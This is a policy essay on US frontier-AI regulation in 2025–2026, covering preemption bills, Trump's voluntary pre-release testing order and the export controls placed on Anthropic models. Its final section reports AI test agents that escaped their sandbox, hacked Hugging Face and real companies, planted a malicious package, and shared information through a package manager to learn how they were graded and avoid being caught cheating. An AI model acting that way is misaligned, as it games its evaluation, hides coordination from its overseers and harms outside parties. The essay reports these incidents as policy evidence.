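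The firm proposed three remedies, none of which would require developers to do anything: legal protection for companies that share information about misuse, fewer obstacles to banks using AI defences, and government purchases of defensive AI.

Its proposal for disclosure was even narrower. Developers of the more powerful base models would answer five questions:

- Who built the model?
- When did it come out, and what period does its training data cover?
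- What is it for, and what kinds of input and output does it handle?
- Which languages does it support?
- What are its terms of service or licence?

a16z compared this list to a nutrition label. Its reasons for keeping it short were that the Constitution limits what the government can force companies to say, that paperwork weighs more on start-ups, and that people should get information they can use. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the list. A hospital choosing a model would have more use for the results of a security test than for a list of supported languages.

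Even if the federal office found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer could publish a complete set of "model facts" without mentioning it. a16z did not say whether developers would have to submit models for testing, whether the office would publish its findings, or who would act on a bad result. The offer would therefore have let the government learn about catastrophic risk without requiring developers to reduce it.

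In exchange, Congress would regulate model development and the states would regulate harmful uses. This division would have ended laws like California's SB 53.

The text suggests that a16z wrote the roadmap between October 2025 and April 2026. It quotes Governor Newsom's October 2025 veto of a bill restricting children's use of chatbots. It discusses AI-assisted cyberattacks at length but never mentions Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which a later policy paper would very probably have mentioned. If a16z did write the roadmap before the announcement, Mythos cannot explain why a16z proposed the tests, and the moratorium's defeat becomes a more likely reason.

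### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after the Mythos announcement and cited it as her reason, according to Bullock. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to gather comments before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

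The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, because a frontier model:

- gives help with a CBRN weapon that is not publicly available;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
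- evades the control of its developer or user.

The numbers match SB 53's. The definition gives more weight to loss of control than the Action Plan did but, surprisingly, it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step to shut down a region's hospitals, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, even though Mythos made people worry about this kind of misuse.

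A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer, which settles a question the Commerce Department left open in its 2024 reporting rule. A developer with such a model and more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also have to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally.

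The draft would therefore have required most of what a16z wanted developers to disclose, and a good deal that it left out:

| Information | a16z's roadmap | Draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Period the training data covers | Yes | In a government template, under a pilot programme |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk, with results | No | Yes |
| Part that outsiders played in the assessments | No | Yes |
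| Company's framework for managing the risk | No | Yes, above $500 million in revenue |

Companies could black out trade secrets and security details. They would have 15 days to report a theft of model weights, a failure of safeguards or a loss of control, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

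Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the audits as twice-yearly.

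The standard for "good enough" was a comparison of costs and benefits. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of how probable and how large each was. One way to write that is

$$\sum_i p_i B_i > \sum_j q_j L_j$$

where $B_i$ is a possible benefit and $p_i$ its probability, and $L_j$ is a possible catastrophic loss and $q_j$ its probability. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, and the result could depend on which auditor the company hires.

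The test differs from Thierer's anti-catastrophe principle, some versions of which require a harm to be highly probable. Under this test, a very large loss can outweigh a tiny probability. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, four times the benefit in the example. Obernolte may not have intended it, but his draft would in principle let an auditor take extinction seriously even while considering it extremely unlikely.

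The draft would give CAISI the statutory basis it lacked and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. CAISI would evaluate American and foreign systems, license the auditors and review their reports. The draft would also bar any government from using information a company gave CAISI to regulate the activity the information described. This addressed a fear that opponents of Biden's order had expressed in 2024, that reports would lead to regulation. Read literally, the provision conflicts with CAISI's duty to refer problems from audits to the attorney general for enforcement.

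None of these provisions required AI models to be licensed. Bullock points out that it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The draft penalised a company for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but did not clearly require it to follow the auditor's advice. Auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would remove one reason for them to be strict.

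### Where development ends and use begins

For three years, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, enforce laws that apply to everyone, and let injured people sue. a16z had proposed a similar division between development and use. The division is less clean than it sounds, because many harms that appear in use have to be fixed in training.

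A state law that forbids chatbots to flirt with children looks like a law on deployment, because it regulates what a company offers to the public. But if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a developer could argue that the state is really regulating development. Bullock thinks courts would probably accept that kind of argument. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the court found that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

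On that reading, the draft would override much more than the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expects it to also end Colorado's new law and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office gave a shorter list in a document that Roll Call describes. The list included a California law on disclosing training data, part of another on watermarks, and the three states' frontier laws, which her office said the draft would "federalize".

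The wording allows some room for Trahan's view. "Specifically regulating" is narrower than "relating to", which courts have read very broadly in other statutes. But no earlier preemption law used "specifically regulating", so no court has interpreted it.

### Objections from both sides

Trahan lost support among people who worry about AI risk because she conceded on preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little to justify overriding the states. The House Democrats' own commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including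 Utah's Fiefia, wrote that the industry would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

Republicans and companies also objected. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* also mentions opposition from some in industry. a16z's policy staff had a reason to object, because they disliked SB 53's published safety frameworks and the draft, as Bullock notes, copied some of SB 53's provisions almost word for word.

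Timing was a practical danger. A preemption period that expires three years after enactment presumably begins on enactment, but the federal replacement would arrive in stages:

| Time after enactment | What would happen |
|---|---|
| At once | State laws on AI development lapse |
| Within 60 days | The Commerce Department sets up CAISI under the new statute |
| Within about five months | CAISI gets a director |
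| Within 180 days | CAISI opens a channel for incident reports |
| Within one year | Large developers publish their frameworks |
| After three years | Preemption ends, and so does CAISI's statutory basis |

For up to a third of the preemption period, a company could have no duty under state or federal law to publish a safety framework. Companies that already publish one might well continue, but a careless company could legally withdraw its framework. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, later asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That would close the gap with little added burden on developers, who already comply with the state laws.

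The expiry date was also awkward, because states would regain their powers just as the federal testing office lost its legal basis, unless Congress renewed it.

Bullock makes the best case for accepting some version of the bargain. If AI does become a serious danger to national security, he argues, the federal government will have to deal with it, because states lack the money, the staff and the constitutional authority. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should start now. He illustrates the limits of state power with xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms. California cannot realistically make the company say more. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents and write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, which matter because the companies that auditors check also pay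 their fees.

He still judged the draft "net-negative" as written. He worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks harder to deny. He also doubted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would make the new duties a priority. He thought a fair exchange would override only state laws on the subjects the federal rules cover.

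### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan did roughly that seven weeks later. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept the frontier-model part of the draft and changed the terms of the exchange. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the new version:

| | Draft Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it blocks | Any that specifically regulate AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
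| Expiry of preemption | Three years | None listed |
| State laws protecting children | No separate exemption in the summary | Exempt |
| Help with a cyber weapon | Not in the definition of catastrophic risk | Included |
| Outside checks | Audits above $500 million in revenue | Annual compliance audits for large developers; continuous assessment for the very largest |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None listed | Commerce Department orders |

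A developer's size category now depended on its spending as well as its revenue. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For the very largest developers, the thresholds were $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The emergency power was the biggest addition. If an auditor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and it could appeal to the courts. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

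This power is still not licensing, because a developer needs no permission until the government finds an imminent danger. Many light-touch advocates could also defend it, since the requirement of an imminent catastrophe closely resembles Thierer's exception. The bill would protect companies from improvised measures by making these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds. Even so, Obernolte had gone from supporting a moratorium with no federal safety rules to sponsoring a power to halt development. This was a large concession on government measures, but it is poor evidence of what he believed about catastrophe, because he needed Democratic votes.

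### The bill in December 2026

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Neither had approved it by November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers, which changed the negotiations by giving Trahan less reason to hurry. Obernolte told reporters that Republicans still hoped the House would pass the bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

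On 19 November she published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The revised version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, was drafting his own testing and audit bill, also with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

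A federal floor gives the companies much less of what they wanted, because they would have to comply with both the federal rules and every stricter state law. CCIA had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and it is even less relevant to a bill that covers a handful of frontier developers and leaves stricter state laws in place. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

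Schruers, Butler and Fiefia debated federal preemption in Washington on 1 December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that all three wanted more oversight of AI. Schruers said that companies wanted one consistent standard and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which ordinary legal principles could resolve any direct conflicts. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

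A strong enough national standard might satisfy all of them on frontier safety, since few states would have a reason to go further. It would be harder to settle who decides whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required fewer audits than Congress but faster incident reports, a company could argue in court that the law falls below the federal minimum. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the bill's text, which might specify who decides.

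## The Mythos model and voluntary pre-release testing

While Congress debated preemption, the White House had to decide how to respond to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not plan to release it to the public.

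### What Mythos could do

In a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

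Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to fix software flaws before attackers could use them, so it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It also warned that other developers, possibly including some who cared less about safety, would soon have models with the same abilities.

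Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos sound impressive, and some people dismissed the announcement as "doomer hype". Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and then drafted much of the AI Action Plan, thought the sceptics were wrong to bet against AI progress.

The best independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To take over the whole network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across many machines, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had finished. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

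The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI had told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment.

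In a later test, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the original, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models that succeeded nine times between them would differ by three or more successes over a third of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos on the first simulation, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's decision to withhold its model gave defenders only weeks of extra time.

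A government laboratory had now watched a model break into a network, which was the kind of evidence advocates of light-touch policy had long asked for. Adam Thierer's exception to permissionless innovation applies only to tangible and immediate harms.

### From Mythos to a draft order

The White House's cyber office was working on a framework for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One of two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said this work began before Mythos caused alarm. By early May, officials were also considering an executive order that would have the government vet all new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, adds that some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but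 not the power to block their release.

The Commerce Department, meanwhile, was extending CAISI's voluntary tests. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Officials then took the announcement off the web. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, in the newsletter thezvi, a *Washington Post* reporter blamed a dispute between departments. The cyber office wanted a large new evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, and Commerce opposed it.

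Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute sided with Commerce. He thought giving the intelligence agencies control would be even worse than an "FDA for AI", and recalled that the agencies had opposed strong encryption and pressed companies for backdoors into their products. By then he was arguing over which office should run the tests, though he still opposed making them mandatory.

David Sacks objected to the whole effort, accusing officials of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy, the "classic 'never let a crisis go to waste' strategy". He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved responsibly without one. Anthropic had voluntarily held its model back, but the next company to build such a model might not, and Anthropic had warned that less careful developers would catch up.

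Sacks was by then losing his formal role. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, wrote that he was pushed out as AI czar in March, though CBS News dates this to May. Nguyen attributed the change in policy to his departure, Mythos and new AI rules in other countries.

The government was already influencing who could use Mythos. According to Lee's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026), it blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing on 30 April. The government had no published procedure for such a decision at the time.

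### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. The White House had invited the heads of the leading technology companies, and some were already on their way when he cancelled. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

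Under the draft, a company could choose to give federal agencies access to a frontier model up to 90 days before release, so the agencies could look for dangerous abilities and prepare defences. The draft contained no penalties and ruled out compulsory licensing. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

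Reports agree that Sacks phoned Trump before the cancellation. Officials had briefed him on the draft, and he had indicated that he could live with it. Late on Wednesday night he began to raise objections, and on Thursday morning he called the president without warning White House staff. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which draws on the *Washington Post*, gives his arguments and the officials' answers:

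| Sacks's objection | Officials' answer |
|---|---|
| Companies would feel they had to wait for clearance, whatever the order said | Participation was voluntary |
| Reviews would delay even small updates to existing models | Small updates were outside the scheme |
| A later administration could use the system as a weapon | A later president would not be bound by this order anyway |

Sacks was probably right about the pressure on companies. A developer that skips the review and then sees criminals use its model will have trouble justifying that choice, and one that sells to the government has a further reason to cooperate. His argument about a later administration is stronger than the officials allowed. A new president can write a new order, but making tests compulsory is much easier once the staff, the benchmarks and the companies' habits are in place. The objection about small updates was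 the easiest to meet, since it required only clearer drafting.

The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are disputed. The *Washington Post*, citing three anonymous sources, reported that both had warned Trump that the vetting could hold back AI. Musk denied that he had helped to stop the order, writing that he still did not know what was in it and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

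The *Post*'s chronology partly resolves the conflict. In the Greek news site Enikos's summary of it, one source said that Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. Trump spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later that afternoon, then told his staff that the order could not go ahead. Musk and Meta could therefore be right that the ceremony was already off, though Musk and Zuckerberg could still have made Trump firmer in his decision. The evidence that Sacks stopped the signing is much stronger than the evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg did.

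### What Trump signed on 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a version of the order after all. Ball, who had read the leaked draft, found the new text almost the same apart from the shorter window:

| | Leaked draft, May | Executive Order 14409, June |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out, in nearly identical words |
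| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties for developers | None | None |

The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with other offices, develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities.
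2. The director of the NSA consults other officials, sets the threshold and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

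The section ends with a provision that it may not be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order did not prescribe what happens if a model does badly. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order also provided no new money.

Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence. The Treasury was to run a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

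A test of hacking ability can identify a dangerous model even if it was trained with too little compute to reach Biden's threshold. But nobody can run the test until at least an early version of the model exists.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a published set of hacking problems could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. A secret threshold is harder to justify. Ball complained that most lab staff have no security clearance, so researchers would not know whether the order covered the models they were training. He bet that officials were hiding their failure to agree on anything better than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Trump had revoked. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. The order partly addresses both complaints by letting agencies share results with developers "as appropriate".

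The tests cover only hacking. The order left out CBRN weapons, which the Action Plan had included, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test for other dangers under its own agreements, but the order reduced its parent agency, NIST, to a consulting role and put the NSA in charge of designating models, an arrangement close to the one Chilson had feared.

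Three days later, in a separate national security memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The administration thus treated control as a quality to look for when buying AI, as it had in the Action Plan, and did not include it in the tests for covered models.

### Why Sacks accepted it

According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. He also said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not to each new version of an existing model.

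The first reason is sound. Companies already test a model for some weeks before they release it, and government testers can work at the same time. Some developers now release models less than ninety days apart, so a full ninety-day review could have put them a model generation behind.

His second reason depends on a private understanding, because the order does not mention a step-change and leaves the threshold to the NSA's director, who could set it low enough to catch every new frontier model. The revision also did not meet the objections Sacks made in May. If companies would have felt obliged to take part in a 90-day review, they will feel obliged to take part in a 30-day one, and a later administration can abuse either. Evidently he cared most about delay, or decided he could not get better terms.

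Sacks presented the revised order as a success. Ball thought it was a "significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing" but still a mistake. He thought the government was laying the groundwork for licensing, and he could not see what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. thezvi reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who takes extinction risk very seriously, had both thought the earlier draft was probably worse than nothing. Ball did support some oversight, and in May he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, had called for compulsory audits of developers' safety claims by independent experts.

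Chilson's criticism was milder. He welcomed the exclusion of licensing and the shorter window, but found that the government had no deadline for deciding whether to preview a model, or for giving its advice on who could have the model after the 30 days. A review of "up to 30 days" could therefore take much longer, and officials could use the missing deadlines "to pick winners and losers".

### June 2026: who ordered what

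The government made its first big decision about a frontier model after the order ten days after Trump signed it, before the new system existed. The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners, against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public model that Anthropic had built on Mythos, with safeguards to keep users away from its hacking abilities.

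| Date | Who acted | Decision | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department | No foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Binding directive |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Disables both models for everyone | Its way of complying |
| 26 June | US government | Some "trusted" American organisations may use Mythos 5 | Partial reversal of the directive |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | At the government's request |
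| 30 June | Commerce Department | Lifts the controls on both models | Letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick |

The government's directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models altogether. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* says that an American official confirmed the directive, and describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

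Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it acted against. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said this method had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

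If Anthropic's account is right, the decision is hard to defend, though officials may have known something they did not tell the company. Anthropic had admitted when it released Fable that no company could prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that suspends a model after any successful jailbreak would suspend every model. A workable rule needs to distinguish jailbreaks that expose minor flaws from those that give criminals most of Mythos's capabilities, and the government had published no such rule.

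Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose", and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Ball said he could not tell whether the June directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, but called it "simply cartoonish" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The later restriction on GPT-5.6 is evidence against the idea that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, although they asked OpenAI to act and ordered Anthropic to.

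The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic. He wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at your ...".

Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the export controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote in a post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

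Lutnick did not break the order, although "approve" sounds like the preclearance that Trump had ruled out four weeks earlier. The order's exclusion of licensing covers only powers claimed under that section, and Lutnick was using separate export-control powers, under which the government already issues licences. The clause was meant to reassure companies, but it did not protect them from those powers.

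### Did opposition to rules leave only discretion?

Thierer told Politico in mid-June that the government's vetting was now "not voluntary at all". He did not want "politically unfavored actors" to have to pull their models off the world market late on a Friday afternoon, and said that the order had failed to bring the clarity it promised (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Sam Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Mike Masnick of Techdirt, also quoted in The Week, recalls that Marc Andreessen was among the investors who protested much earlier against a much milder measure, the voluntary testing that the Biden administration arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic.

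Critics replied that the opponents of regulation had caused this problem themselves. Saif Khan, who had advised Biden on technology, argued that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had not hired experts or prepared, and were left with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relays his remarks from Politico, also reports that some people in the industry now missed Biden-style regulation. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the administration had discovered that it needed to redo something it had "hastily dismantled".

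Part of this argument is well supported. By June 2026 the United States had no statute that defined a dangerous model, set a deadline for reviewing one or let a company appeal. The people who might have written such rules had spent three years opposing them. CAISI was still a small office with no statutory basis. When officials decided they had to act quickly on Fable, they used a power Congress had created for other purposes.

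But Biden's order would not have prevented the suspension, because it gave companies no protection against export controls. If Trump had kept the order, Lutnick would have known more about Fable and been just as free to stop it. Khan's former colleagues had also applied export controls to AI, including model weights.

Khan also exaggerated how unprepared the government was. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations, and Anthropic says the US government took part in weeks of tests of Fable's safeguards before the launch. The government then suspended the model. It had some testers, but no agreed standard for what counted as failure and no rule about which department decided. Khan's claim that the restrictions amounted to an "almost complete moratorium" on new releases was soon out of date, because the Commerce Department lifted its controls within days.

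Officials still had alternatives, despite the opposition to rules. Lutnick could have given Anthropic written evidence and a week to answer it. Trump could have put a deadline and a right of appeal into his order, neither of which needs an act of Congress. Sacks and the companies that lobbied with him share some of the blame, because in May they concentrated on shortening the review and keeping it voluntary. They got both, but companies learned very little from the resulting process about what officials could do after the 30 days.

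The light-touch advocates also did not all want the same policy. Ball wanted a federal law with audits, and Thierer had been asking Congress to take the lead since 2024. The charge applies better to Andreessen, if Masnick is right that Andreessen opposed even voluntary tests.

Clear rules would not have kept politics out of testing either. Warner, who wanted stricter oversight, warned that officials might use the tests to make companies change their products for partisan reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, shared that fear and was glad the order did not require licensing. A statute can limit the danger by requiring officials to give reasons for their decisions and letting a judge review those reasons. Anthropic did not get those protections on 12 June.

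By the end of the month, some of the industry was asking for rules. Paul Lekas of SIIA, the software trade association that had asked for lighter reporting requirements in 2024, said there was a "real need for a formal process" instead of one-off licences. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with fair and transparent procedures. The FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks after the suspension, would give the commerce secretary that power and provide for the hearing and appeal that Anthropic had lacked. The administration also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI companies, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

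## Agent incidents, the White House accord and the midterm elections

Trump's June order dealt with models that companies were about to release. The next alarm came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

### What the agents did

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* reports that OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test. The agents combined several software flaws to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and gained access to internal systems and credentials. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone, and said they were looking for the answers to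 the test.

Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gave a somewhat different account to a panel on Capitol Hill in October. He said the agents had used a software package manager as a message board to share information, and had attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was grading them and avoid being caught cheating (reported in Keith 2026, *Panel*). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went to law enforcement before it knew that an AI lab was responsible.

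Anthropic then checked its own tests. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by thezvi, reports that a miscommunication had given the test environment full internet access, and that Anthropic's models had broken into real companies in three cases. In one case the model recognised that the target was real and stopped. In the other two it carried on, and the attacks included planting a malicious software package that was downloaded 15 times. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) mentions later disclosures of attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

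In 2023, opponents of regulation could fairly point out that there was little evidence of AI systems causing harm by acting against their developers' intentions, but after July 2026 they no longer could. The harm from the break-in was still far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had also given its models a hacking task with their safeguards lowered, so the incident is weak evidence of how a released model would behave.

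The incidents also bear on the disagreement between Adam Thierer and Nick Bostrom about trial and error, because they were small accidents that came before any large one. But such accidents can serve as warnings only if someone notices them. According to thezvi, the OpenAI model had been loose for more than a week before the company noticed, and Anthropic found its own cases only because it went back to look.

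### Loss of control, poor security or a case for the courts

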